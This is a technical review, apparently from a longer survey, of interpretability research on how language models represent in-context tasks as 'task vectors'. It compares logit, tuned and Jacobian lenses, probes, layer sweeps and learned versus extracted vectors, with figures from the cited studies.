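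$$d = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{c} P_{\text{few-shot}}(c \mid x)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{few-shot}}(c \mid x)}{P_{\text{vector}}(c \mid x)}\right].$$

This measure is zero only if the two distributions agree on every query. It doesn't require the correct answers, so it can be used on unlabelled data.

They tested whether $d$ correlates with accuracy using four existing extraction methods, two models and four classification tasks, with 20 random sets of examples for each combination. Lower $d$ was associated with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6 in magnitude. They then designed a method to reduce $d$ by fitting a linear map that uses the last zero-shot state to predict how examples would shift that state. On Llama-3.1-8B, this method gave the lowest $d$ on all eight tasks and the best average accuracy, 75.5%. This supports the criterion, but the method predicts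 a different shift for each query, and some of the gain may come from that flexibility rather than from reducing $d$.

The sum runs only over the task's labels, so with two labels $d$ depends on the logit difference and not on $A$. Suppose the examples would have produced the state $(4, 5, 2, 2)$ in the four-dimensional case. Adding $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ to the original state then makes $d$ worse, from 0.10 to 0.20, but reduces the divergence over the full vocabulary from 0.61 to 0.19, because it takes so much probability away from "other".

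$d$ is a good measure of how faithfully a vector reproduces the effect of the examples, but not always of how useful the vector is, because the few-shot distribution can be wrong and a vector with a low $d$ copies its mistakes. Kwon and colleagues found a case where departing from that distribution helps. When they transferred task vectors from Qwen-2.5-72B to the 7-billion-parameter version, the smaller model reached 92.7% on DBpedia, a task of sorting encyclopedia entries into categories, compared with 83.5% when it had examples in its own prompt.

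### Reading the layers in between

Comparing outputs shows that the vector has an effect, but not how that effect develops after the injection. The oldest tool for this is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's own last steps to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^l).$$

The result is what the model would output if every layer after $l$ added nothing. In GPT-2, the readings often settled near the final prediction well before the last layer. Earlier readings were generally wrong but often sensible. After "model with 175", for instance, an early reading was "million", though the model finally predicted a comma. In another prompt, where the model had to repeat the word "plasma", that word became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

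For a task vector, the informative quantity is the difference between the reading with the vector and the reading without it, at the same layer and for the same query. Nadaf's main comparison instead sets readings from runs without the vector against outputs from runs with it. A low reading there may only mean that, without the vector, the model wasn't working out the answer in the first place. (Nadaf also took readings after injection, and those are the better evidence.)

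An early layer may already contain the answer even when the logit lens shows nothing there. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its hidden states from layer to layer without losing any information, and the unembedding would then produce nonsense everywhere but at the end. In the four-dimensional example, suppose an early layer stores the answer in the fourth coordinate, giving $(0, 0, 2, 3)$, and a later layer moves it to the second, giving $(0, 3, 2, 0)$. The logit lens shows a tie between "positive" and "negative" before the move and a logit difference of 3.3 after it, though both states contain the answer.

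Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found such problems in real models:

- The later layers add something that isn't zero on average, and the logit lens leaves this constant out.
- The directions in which hidden states vary most drift from layer to layer, and often change sharply at the last one.
- A few coordinates can have an enormous variance. The final normalization divides by the length of the whole state, so one huge coordinate shrinks all the others.

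In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution over tokens differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differed by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a trained correction for each layer:

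$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h^l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h^l + b_l).$$

The matrix $A_l$ can rotate and rescale the state, and $b_l$ adds the missing constant. Belrose and colleagues froze the model and trained both on ordinary text to minimize the KL divergence from the model's final distribution. The corrected readings predicted the next token much better than the plain ones and were far less biased. When the team removed directions from the model's hidden states, those with a large effect on the tuned lens's output also tended to affect the model's output more than others did.

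Nadaf uses a more restricted "tuned lens", which multiplies each coordinate by its own factor and adds a constant. It is trained to match the final hidden state rather than the output distribution. Nadaf concludes that a difference in coordinates between layers can't explain the answers that the logit lens misses. But this lens can't move anything from one coordinate to another, so it would fail on the small example above just as the logit lens does. The result rules out differences of scale and offset, but not rotation.

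The full tuned lens has the opposite problem, because it can predict an answer before the model has computed it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared lenses on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to identify Mars from a description and then give its colour. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward, with "Mars" ranked lower, if at all. In the first third of the network, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_l$, which is the same for every prompt. A good score at those depths therefore mostly reflects which tokens are common, rather than anything in the hidden state.

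### A lens based on causal effects

Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens as a better reader. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, in this case the change in each coordinate of the final state per small change in each coordinate of an earlier one. They average it over 1,000 prompts, over token positions $t$, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ onward:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{L}_{t'}}{\partial h^{l}_{t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h^l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h^l).$$

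When $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this method reduces to the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, which is fitted to whatever correlates with the output, $J_l$ is derived from how a change in the state affects the output.

The Jacobian lens, logit lens and tuned lens were tested on six sets of prompts in which the model must go through a known intermediate word, such as "Mars", that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found these words most reliably on every set, though it was only modestly better than the logit lens on two of them. The tuned lens was the least reliable. On questions with several steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses.

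The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three methods at predicting the final output through most of the network. The team regards this as a feature because the tool is meant to find intermediate steps. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and it has entries only for single tokens. The main comparisons come from Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't inspect, but the team released code that others can run on open models.

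Applied to an injected task vector $t$, the lens gives $W_U J_l\,t$ up to normalization, which estimates the vector's average effect on the logits. This estimate is the same for every query, so it could show that a "give the capital" vector favours capitals in general, but not that it favours Paris after France and Cairo after Egypt. Averaging over contexts removes the interaction between task and query that makes the vector useful. The lens is still an improvement for reading the hidden states after the injection, where the later layers may already have combined the task and the query.

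### Projecting the vector by itself

A quicker check leaves out the hidden state altogether and puts only the task vector through the last steps:

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(t).$$

Researchers then look at the highest-scoring tokens. Nadaf, for example, counts how many of the top 50 are correct outputs for any query of the task.

Normalizing the vector discards its size. In the four-dimensional example, $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0.04, 0, 0, 0)$ both project to logits of 2, 2 and 0, but adding the first to the state $(0, 1, 2, 2)$ changes the top token, while adding the second has almost no effect. The projection also shows the two answers tied for first place. In the real output after adding the first vector, "positive" leads with a probability of 0.57 to 0.26, because the state already contained that preference.

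The projection gives the limit from the previous section, the output as the vector's strength grows without bound, where every query gets the same answer. Answer tokens in the projection therefore support the idea that the vector pushes toward them directly. Gibberish is weak evidence about whether the vector works, because the later layers may turn the vector into answers that depend on the query.

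### Splitting the logits into contributions

Because the final state is a sum, researchers can also use direct logit attribution, which splits each logit into one contribution per head, MLP or injection. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego et al., 2023) uses this method to trace why GPT-2 prefers one verb form over another, such as "has" over "have". The paper analyzes the difference between the two logits, which removes anything that raises both equally.

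Their equations leave out the final normalization, and so do those in a recent survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). To include it, the usual approach is to freeze the scale at the value from the actual run. With $s = \mathrm{RMS}(h^L)$, a component that adds $c$ to the final state contributes

$$\frac{(u_1 - u_2)\cdot(g * c)}{s}$$

to the logit difference $D$, and for RMSNorm the contributions of all components add up exactly to $D$.

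An injection changes the scale itself, though, and a frozen scale hides that change. Suppose a vector $t$ enters at an earlier layer and the later layers respond by adding $R$ to what they would have written anyway. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the scales without and with the vector, and $D$ and $D'$ the two logit differences. Then

$$D' - D = \frac{(u_1-u_2)\cdot(g*t)}{s} + \frac{(u_1-u_2)\cdot(g*R)}{s} + \left(1 - \frac{s'}{s}\right)D'.$$

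The change in $D$ has three sources: the vector itself, the later layers' response to it, and the new scale. In the four-dimensional example, where the vector is $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, the first two terms are zero. The scale grows by a factor of $5/3$, so the last term is $-\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.80 = -0.53$, which accounts for the whole drop in $D$ from 1.33 to 0.80. Direct logit attribution would show no effect of the vector on $D$.

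Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. They replaced a last-layer neuron's activation with its average value and recorded how much the model's loss changed, ignoring the sign. That is the total effect. They then repeated the calculation with the normalization scale held at its original value, which gives the direct effect. The ratio

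$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

is meant to be the fraction of the effect that runs through the normalization. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two effects hardly differed, so freezing the scale is usually harmless there. For six neurons that the team suspected of adjusting the model's confidence, the gap was large.

The same calculation works for an added vector, but the ratio can be negative. If the vector lies entirely in the unread fourth coordinate, the direct effect is zero and the ratio is 1, as it should be. For $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, with "positive" as the right answer, the loss falls by 0.61 in total but would have fallen by 0.83 at the old scale. The ratio is then −0.37, which can't be read as a fraction of the total effect. This happens whenever the change of scale works against the direct effect, so the total and direct effects are worth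 reporting separately. If the vector enters before the last layer, freezing only the final scale leaves the later layers' response in the "direct" effect.

### Trained probes and shuffled labels

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the right answer, from hidden states. Unlike a fixed readout, it can find information in whatever form the model stores it. But a flexible probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the hidden state.

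Nadaf guards against this with a control that originated with Hewitt and Liang. The main probe is a two-layer network that predicts answers for words that weren't in its training data. Nadaf trains a second, identical probe on the same states but shuffles the answers among the words. Since the shuffled answers have no connection to the words, any success the second probe has on new words must come from shortcuts, such as predicting common answers. Nadaf counts the information as present only if the main probe scores at least 5 points higher than the control.

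On the task of naming an object's colour, the real probe had the right colour among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time, but the control scored 88–99%. There are so few common colours that ten guesses cover most of them whatever the object is, so the probe's high score is not evidence that the hidden state contains the colour. On the task of giving a word's first letter, in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the real probe reached 91% and the control 35%, so the hidden state evidently does contain the letter.

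The test can't show whether the colour is present, because guessing alone already scores up to 99%, which leaves even a perfect probe almost no room to do better. Nadaf therefore goes too far in listing the colour task among those whose answers no decoder could recover. Scoring only the first guess would have been more informative.

### Does the model normally use that direction?

A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. Injection has a similar weakness, because an injected vector may affect the output through a route that the model doesn't use in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues, whom Nadaf cites, called these routes "dormant pathways".

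Patching a single direction can mislead an experimenter, as an example with two coordinates shows. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 after examples of antonyms and −1 after examples of capitals, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in every ordinary run, but a positive value would make the later layers produce antonyms. Replacing the capitals state's component along the direction $(1, 1)$ with the antonym state's component changes the capitals state from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, so the model produces antonyms. In ordinary runs, the model's choice between the tasks must depend on something else, because the first coordinate is unused and the second is always 0. But $(1, 1)$ looks like the model's representation of the task, because it distinguishes the two tasks and patching it changes the output.

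Replacing the whole state, as Hendel and colleagues did, would have exposed the mistake, because the real antonym state $(1, 0)$ has no effect on the later layers in this example. The mistake is most likely with learned task vectors, because gradient descent optimizes only for the right output and here would directly adjust the second coordinate.

One test is to remove the task vector's direction from few-shot runs. If accuracy holds up, the model has some other way of representing the task. Another test is to inject the vector while holding a suspected route to the output at its ordinary values. Gurnee and colleagues did this for vectors that represent concepts. They split each vector into a part made of a few Jacobian-lens directions, which held only 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. They then used each part to replace the concept Claude was representing with another. The small part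 brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also kept the relevant lens directions at their ordinary values in every layer, the remainder's 5% fell to zero, so even that small effect had depended on later layers writing the concept back into those directions.

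## At which layers does a task vector form and work?

A task vector can work only if it is extracted after the model has inferred the task from its examples and injected early enough for the remaining layers to apply the task to the query. Researchers use a layer sweep to look for the layers that meet both conditions. They inject the vector at one layer, measure the accuracy, and repeat this for every layer.

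### The layer sweeps of 2023

Hendel and colleagues tested task vectors at different layers in seven models (three sizes of LLaMA, GPT-J, and three sizes of Pythia). Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer. In the LLaMA models, the peak came at a similar layer, although the smallest has 32 layers and the largest 60. Their method preserves 80–90% of ordinary accuracy, but this figure applies only to the best layer, which they chose using a separate set of queries.

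Part of this shape follows from the method. Before the first layer, the state at the final arrow is the arrow's embedding in both prompts, so swapping one for the other changes nothing. After the last layer, the saved state already determines the output, which answers the dummy query. If the dummy query is "Plum", the model would answer "Purple" even when the real query is corn. Accuracy therefore has to be low at both ends. The drop at late layers is weak evidence about what those layers can use, because the state injected there increasingly represents the answer to the dummy query.

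The test with conflicting examples is more informative about where the task forms, because the layers above the injection could have overridden the vector but mostly didn't. In a third pair of tasks, the examples called for the next letter of the alphabet, which the model gave 92% of the time without an injection. With an injected vector for converting to uppercase, it gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. This suggests that the model has mostly inferred the task by the injection layer, at least when the task is this simple.

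The results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In GPT-J, the saved state did better than real examples at giving the next letter (100% against 86%) but much worse at giving the last item of a list (64% against 100%). In the smallest Pythia model, the saved state reached 76% on translating Spanish to English but only 26% on English to Spanish, where real examples reached 76%.

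Todd and colleagues avoided the problem with the dummy query because a function vector averages over many prompts, so it contains no particular answer. When they added the same vector at each layer in turn, it had strong effects in the early and middle layers and almost none in the late ones. The largest models showed the strongest effects and the sharpest drop in later layers. For their main tests they used a layer about a third of the way up: layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX, and 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. There, the vectors for 34 further tasks reached an average accuracy of 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

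They take the drop as evidence that a function vector starts a computation. If the vector simply pushed the output toward certain words, the residual stream would carry that push to the end from any layer, and late injection would work as well as early injection. Antonyms give a separate argument. Suppose that adding a fixed vector $v$ turned the representation of "big" into that of "small", and the representation of "small" into that of "big". Then

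$$v = w_{\text{small}} - w_{\text{big}} \quad\text{and}\quad v = w_{\text{big}} - w_{\text{small}},$$

which is possible only if $v = 0$ and the two words have the same representation. A fixed shift between word representations can't produce antonyms in both directions, but function vectors do, so the later layers must be combining the vector with the query.

This argument is convincing for antonyms, but it doesn't show that late layers are unable to use any task vector. The heads that supply a function vector are mostly in the early and middle layers, so the vector may be in a form that only the next few layers can use. Its norm also stays the same throughout the sweep, while the scale of the hidden states varies a good deal between layers, and so does how far the vector turns them.

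### Training a separate vector for each layer

A learned task vector removes both difficulties, because gradient descent can find a direction and norm that suit the layer. Yang and colleagues minimize the negative log-probability of the correct answers. If an answer has several tokens, the loss averages their log-probabilities. They can add vectors at several layers and token positions at once, with a separate vector for each combination of layer and position.

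Training runs for at most ten passes of up to 100 examples each, and stops early if validation accuracy hasn't improved for two passes. The antonym task used 240 word pairs for training, 160 for validation and 400 others for testing.

Three of the seven main tasks come from the earlier work on function vectors: giving a country's capital, a word's first letter in upper case, or a word's antonym. The other four are standard text-classification datasets: SST-2 (the sentiment of a film review), TREC (the type of a question), and SNLI and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another). The eight models are Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Llama 3.2 (3 billion), Qwen2.5 (32 billion) and Yi (34 billion).

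For five of the models, the team compared all three kinds of vector at the middle layer. The figures are accuracies averaged over the seven tasks, with each vector injected at the last token of a zero-shot prompt.

| Model | Layer | Learned vector | Saved hidden state | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 83.49% | 37.80% | 37.30% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 76.26% | 31.69% | 33.28% |
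| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 78.65% | 42.61% | 19.54% |
| Llama-2-7B | 16 | 82.54% | 38.26% | 51.81% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20 | 80.33% | 27.67% | 41.59% |

Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly under 80% with eight examples in the prompt and no vector, so the learned vector did better than the examples. In the larger models, the vector roughly matched the examples or did worse. It scored 78.18% against the examples' 81.93% in Llama-3-70B, 81.37% against 81.33% in Yi-34B, and 75.59% against 85.44% in Qwen2.5-32B.

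The table makes the extracted vectors look worse than they are. The middle layer isn't necessarily their best one, and for function vectors it is well past the depth Todd and colleagues recommend. Learned vectors also benefit from training on up to several hundred correct answers, while the extracted ones come from prompts with eight examples each. But the learned vector's lead doesn't depend on the choice of layer. It held throughout the sweep of Llama-3.1-8B and was especially large in the late layers.

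A trained vector also works at layer 0, the bottom of the network, where a saved state can't help. On SST-2, a single vector at this layer reached 92.89% accuracy. LoRA, a common method that trains a small change to the model's weights, reached 91.63% with twice as many trained parameters.

### Is there a depth limit?

In the late layers, the accuracy of extracted vectors collapses, while that of learned vectors declines with depth but remains well above it. Yang and colleagues conclude that there is no critical depth beyond which the layers cannot use a task vector.

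The logic is simple. When an extracted vector fails at a late layer, either the vector is unsuitable or the remaining layers can't use any vector for the task. If the second explanation were right, training would fail too. A single learned vector that works at that layer is enough to rule it out, for that task. The collapse in the 2023 sweeps was therefore at least partly a property of the extracted vectors. (Learned vectors also differ by depth: when projected onto the vocabulary, the late ones mostly give answer words and the early ones mostly don't.)

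The published sweep averages over all seven tasks, which probably don't behave alike. For sentiment, a task vector that only raises the logits of both labels can be enough if the hidden state already leans toward "positive" for a good review. For capitals, the same kind of vector works only if the state already favours "Paris" over "Cairo" when the query is France, but without a task vector the earlier layers are unlikely to have retrieved the capital.

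The scoring makes this a practical concern. Applying the SNLI vector to SST-2 gave 0.00% accuracy, which would be very unlikely if the output could only be "positive" or "negative". Evidently the output could be any token, so a vector that only promoted the labels would greatly raise accuracy on the four classification tasks. A sweep for capitals alone would better test whether late layers can still apply a task that requires looking something up. Each task may still have its own depth limit, set by the layer at which the model needs to start working on it.

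The token position is just as flexible. In Llama-3.1-8B, a learned vector at the fourth token of the prompt reached 78.39%, although later tokens can access it only through attention. Extracted vectors at the same position reached 2–3%. In Qwen2.5-32B, the learned vector reached only 36.04% there, so models differ in how well they can use a task vector at that position.

Adding more vectors can raise or lower accuracy. Five learned vectors at the last five tokens of the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 86.43%, but combining those five positions with injection at every fourth layer lowered it to 51.39%. The loss came mainly from the three word tasks, and Yang and colleagues suspect overfitting. A learned vector also helped when the prompt already contained eight examples, bringing accuracy to 84.61%, whereas both kinds of extracted vector made the model perform worse than with the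 examples alone.

All of this concerns where a model *can* use a task vector. Finding out where the task normally sits requires states from ordinary prompts.

### A task that appears at one token at a time

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested whether a prompt's task is available throughout the prompt or only at certain tokens. They used three sizes each of the open models Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Every example had a question after "Q:" and an answer after "A:". This layout repeats the same few tokens in every task, so the team could save the hidden state at each one and insert it at the matching token in a zero-shot prompt. They searched for the best layer separately for each kind of token. For the colon before the answer, the best layer was usually in the middle of the network.

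The colon after "A" was also nearly the only token whose state worked. States from the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A" restored almost no accuracy on most tasks, whichever layer they came from and however many examples preceded them. The usable state thus appears just before each answer and is absent at the next "Q".

Information about the task is present all the while. The team trained linear classifiers to tell 14 tasks apart from the hidden state at a single token, and after the first full example these were almost always right, at every kind of token. Differences in vocabulary could explain some of that, since only one task mentions capitals. But accuracy remained high for nine tasks that all work on lists of everyday words. (Some of those nine still differ in the length of the list or the answer, which gives a classifier other clues.)

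Yang and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, one by Han and colleagues and one by Jiang and colleagues, which found that a task vector is more effective when the hidden states for its task are easier to separate from those for other tasks. But in Gemma 3, the tasks were easy to separate at tokens whose states were useless for injection, so good separation isn't sufficient for a working task vector, though it may be necessary.

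Learned vectors work at the fourth token, which suggests that later layers can read a task from other tokens. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is loose. Still, the most natural reading is that attention can fetch a task from many positions, but the model puts the task into a usable form only where it is about to use it.

The state before the answer accumulates evidence. Li and colleagues extracted it after 0 to 32 examples, and on 12 of the 14 tasks in Gemma 3 it became more effective as the examples made the model itself more accurate. The state's norm tended to fall as examples were added, but it rose in some Qwen3 models, so it does not generally indicate how certain the task is.

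Counting was the exception. When the task was to count the colours in a list such as "snake, gold, indigo", or to count the fruit in a list, the state saved after 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave, in all three sizes of Gemma 3. Counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, possibly across several tokens, and one state may not be enough to restart that process. The method could also be the cause, since replacing a state erases what earlier layers had computed about the query at that position. Some difficulties also depend on the model, as the saved state recovered less than half of the accuracy for translating English into French in Qwen3 but not in Gemma 3.

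### A separate vector for each example

Li and colleagues tested only tokens that belong to the layout of the prompt, not the answers inside the examples, such as "Beijing" in "China is Beijing". There was already a reason to test those answers, because the attention heads from which Todd and colleagues build function vectors attend mainly to them.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, call the hidden state at each example's answer a local task vector and the state at the prompt's last token the global one. They compare knowledge tasks, such as naming a capital city, where a single example nearly determines the rule, with categorization tasks, where the model has to infer an arbitrary boundary from several examples. In one categorization task, strings of more than five characters get the label 1 and all others get 0.

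The researchers tested the global vector by copying it into a zero-shot prompt, as in the 2023 experiments. They tested the local vectors with a second prompt that had different examples and random labels, replacing the states at its answer tokens with those from the original prompt. In the first-generation 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, local vectors for the capitals task worked best at layers 6–10 and the global vector at layers 12–15. This fits a two-step process in which the model gathers each example's information at that example's answer, then combines it at the last token.

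The string task showed no such handover. Erasing answer tokens barely changed accuracy on the capitals task until every answer was gone, but on the string task, accuracy fell a little with each one erased. This difference need not reflect two mechanisms. One remaining example is enough to convey "give the capital" but not to locate a boundary, so any method of learning from examples would show the same pattern.

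Each accuracy below is the share of all queries answered correctly, reported for the best layer. "Averaged" means that the global vector is an average over many prompts. The string and coordinate tasks have two labels, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5.

| Model and task | Real examples | Global, one prompt | Global, averaged | Local, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, capitals | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
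| Qwen2.5-7B, string length | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coordinates (16 examples) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Vicuna-7B, coordinates (8 examples) | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the local vectors beat the global vector by 7 to 11 points on categorization but do slightly worse on capitals. The comparison favours the local vectors, though, because their prompt contains examples labelled 0 and 1. The labels are random but still show the model the form of the answer. The global vector's prompt has no examples, and when that vector fails, the model often outputs something that isn't a label, so some of the gap may come from the difference in prompts. Local vectors also fall well short of real examples on these tasks, so they don't contain everything the model uses.

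The advantage of local vectors in categorization has clear exceptions in Zheng and colleagues' results, although they describe it as consistent across models. In Vicuna-7B, a model fine-tuned from LLaMA, the averaged global vector scored 0.80 on the coordinates task, while local vectors and real examples each scored 0.57.

Another of their results fits poorly with their suggestion that local vectors in knowledge tasks become more alike in later layers, which would explain why a single vector can replace them. If they do, replacing the local vectors at every answer in a prompt with their average should do little harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced accuracy on capitals from 0.89 to 0.00, but on string length only from 0.74 to 0.62. The states at the answer tokens probably also represent the particular answers, such as "Beijing" and "Tokyo", and an average of several cities is useless. The evidence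 that the answer tokens come first in the order of layers and the last token later is stronger than the evidence that the local vectors merge.

### How much fits into one vector

The coordinates task shows why one vector might not be enough. Each example is a pair of numbers, labeled 1 if the first number is larger and 0 if it is smaller, such as (1, 3) → 0, (2, 4) → 0, (3, 2) → 1 and (4, 1) → 1. Zheng and colleagues point out that these four examples average to (2.5, 2.5) → 0.5, which lies exactly on the boundary. Swapping all four labels gives the same average, so a vector that represented only the average input and label could not distinguish the rule from its reverse.

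A single vector can still identify the rule if the model also writes, at each answer, the first number minus the second, multiplied by the label minus one half. For the four examples, these products are 1, 1, 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1. Swapping the labels changes the average to −1, so the average shows which rule applies. Whether a single vector suffices therefore depends on both the task and what the model computes from each example before it combines them. That may be why the same task can fail in one model and succeed in another.

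A single vector can also combine two operations that lead to one answer. Todd and colleagues built a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list" from vectors for three other tasks:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}.$$

In GPT-J, this sum gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the function vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. The method doesn't work for every pair of operations. For translating the last word into French, the sum was right only 6% of the time, compared with 45% for ten examples.

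Learned vectors can be added together in a similar way. Yang and colleagues trained one vector to translate English into French and another to turn masculine nouns into feminine ones. The sum of the two vectors turned masculine English nouns into feminine French ones, such as "actor" into "actrice", more accurately than examples in the prompt did.

Task vectors work less well when a task requires several answers in a row. Li and colleagues gave models examples that combined three tasks, such as "upper, Greece, artists" with the answer "lower, Athens, artistes", and saved the state just before the answer. Inserting that state into a zero-shot prompt restored the first task (the antonym) but did little for the other two. When the task was to pick the first, middle and last of five words, the state helped only with the first. It worked better for giving three antonyms in a row or reversing a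 list, though accuracy usually fell from one word to the next.

The later words could still attend to the token with the injected state, so that state presumably contained little useful information for the remaining tasks. In an ordinary run, the model seems to prepare for each of these tasks when it reaches that task, using the examples and the words it has already produced. A vector saved before the first answer is saved too early to contain that preparation.

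## Does a task vector point toward the answer tokens?

In the simplest account, a task vector points toward the unembedding rows of the answer tokens. The residual stream carries the vector to the last layer, where it raises the logits of those tokens. This might be nearly enough for a sentiment task, but in a capitals task the rest of the model would still have to determine whether the answer is Paris or Cairo.

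### The words a function vector decodes to

Todd and colleagues used GPT-J's final steps to convert its function vectors into token probabilities, then listed the most probable tokens. For most tasks, these were possible outputs of the task. The capitals vector gave capitals, for example, and the plural vector gave plural nouns. But the antonym vector gave words about reversal, and the English-to-French vector gave fragments.

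They then tested whether the decoded words are enough to make a working vector. They kept only the 100 most probable tokens, rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1, and optimized a new vector to decode to this shortened distribution. They also optimized a second vector to match the probabilities of all of the roughly 50,000 tokens. The accuracies below are for zero-shot prompts.

| Task | Some top decoded tokens | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 | Rebuilt from all tokens |
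|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Capitalizing a word | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Antonyms | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Plurals | cards, stocks, helmets | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| English to French | masc, embr, è | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | received, changed, killed | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

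Readable words are a poor guide to whether a vector works. The past-tense vector decodes to past-tense verbs but has the lowest accuracy of the six, while the French vector decodes to fragments and is more than twice as accurate. Rebuilding a vector from its top 100 words fails almost completely on four tasks. The partial exception is capitals, where a vector built only to favour a list of mostly capital-like words often led GPT-J to the right capital. The later layers must therefore have combined that vector with the country in the prompt.

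Unless its norm is matched separately, a rebuilt vector with a good direction could fail because it is too short or too long. Matching a decoded distribution doesn't determine the norm, because the final normalization removes length. The shortened distribution could also contribute to the failures, since it gives every token outside the top 100 a probability of zero, while the original vector gives every token a nonzero probability.

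The last column, the full match, has a different interpretation. GPT-J has far more tokens than the 4,096 coordinates of its hidden states, so an exact match on every token's probability would almost certainly determine the vector's direction, apart from a constant added to all coordinates, which LayerNorm removes anyway. For French, the full match recovers nearly all of the original accuracy, although the top words are useless. The vector's useful content evidently shows up as small differences among thousands of improbable tokens, which a list of top words would not show. For capitals, the full match does worse than the top 100 and varies widely between runs (standard deviations of 15 and 18 points), so the fitting procedure is probably unreliable there.

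The French vector also affected more than the next word. When Todd and colleagues added it at the end of an English sentence and at every token generated after that, GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours". In another example, the model translated the word and then continued the sentence in French. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that the vector represents something closer to "write this in French" than to a set of likely answers.

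### Tasks that share their answers

If a task vector's direction depends on the answer tokens, two tasks with the same answers should have similar vectors. Yang and colleagues trained a middle-layer vector five times for each of their seven tasks and compared all 35. Vectors for the same task were close together, and vectors for different tasks were mostly far apart. The exception was SNLI and RTE, which both use the answers "true" and "false" in this setup and whose vectors had a moderate cosine similarity.

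They then used the SNLI vector on the other tasks. It reached 46.21% on RTE, but only 1.30% on capitals, 0.67% on first letters, and 0.00% on antonyms, sentiment and question types. A vector trained on capitals, which shares no answers with the other tasks, didn't transfer to any of them. They conclude that the amount of overlap between tasks' answers limits how far a task vector can generalize.

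The model could have output any token, so a score of 46.21% on RTE means that it gave one of the two labels at least 46% of the time. The SNLI vector apparently encodes "answer true or false", and this transfers to RTE. The score doesn't show that the model can do RTE, since always answering "true" would score about 50%.

But SNLI and RTE are also nearly the same task, since both involve deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The vectors could resemble each other for that reason, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. One could train a second SNLI vector with the answers "yes" and "no" and see whether it still resembles the RTE vector.

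Cosine similarity is also weak evidence about what a vector does. Nadaf extracted vectors from different wordings of the same task and tested each one on the other wordings. The cosine between two vectors explained at most 1.1% of the variation in accuracy beyond what the task explained.

Even if shared answers make two task vectors similar, neither has to point toward the answer tokens at the layer where it is injected. The later layers might, for example, turn one direction at layer 16 into the direction of "true" and "false" by the last layer. Gradient descent would then find that direction for both tasks, and the vectors would be similar even though neither decoded to "true" or "false" at layer 16.

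Yang and colleagues found evidence of such a change with depth on the SST-2 sentiment task. A vector trained for layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B decoded to task-related words, and adding it immediately moved the hidden state closer to the labels' unembedding rows. A vector trained for layer 8 decoded to unrelated tokens, and the hidden state approached those rows only after several more layers. Early vectors became readable after the researchers applied an estimate of the rotation that the later layers perform.

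### Injection where the logit lens finds nothing

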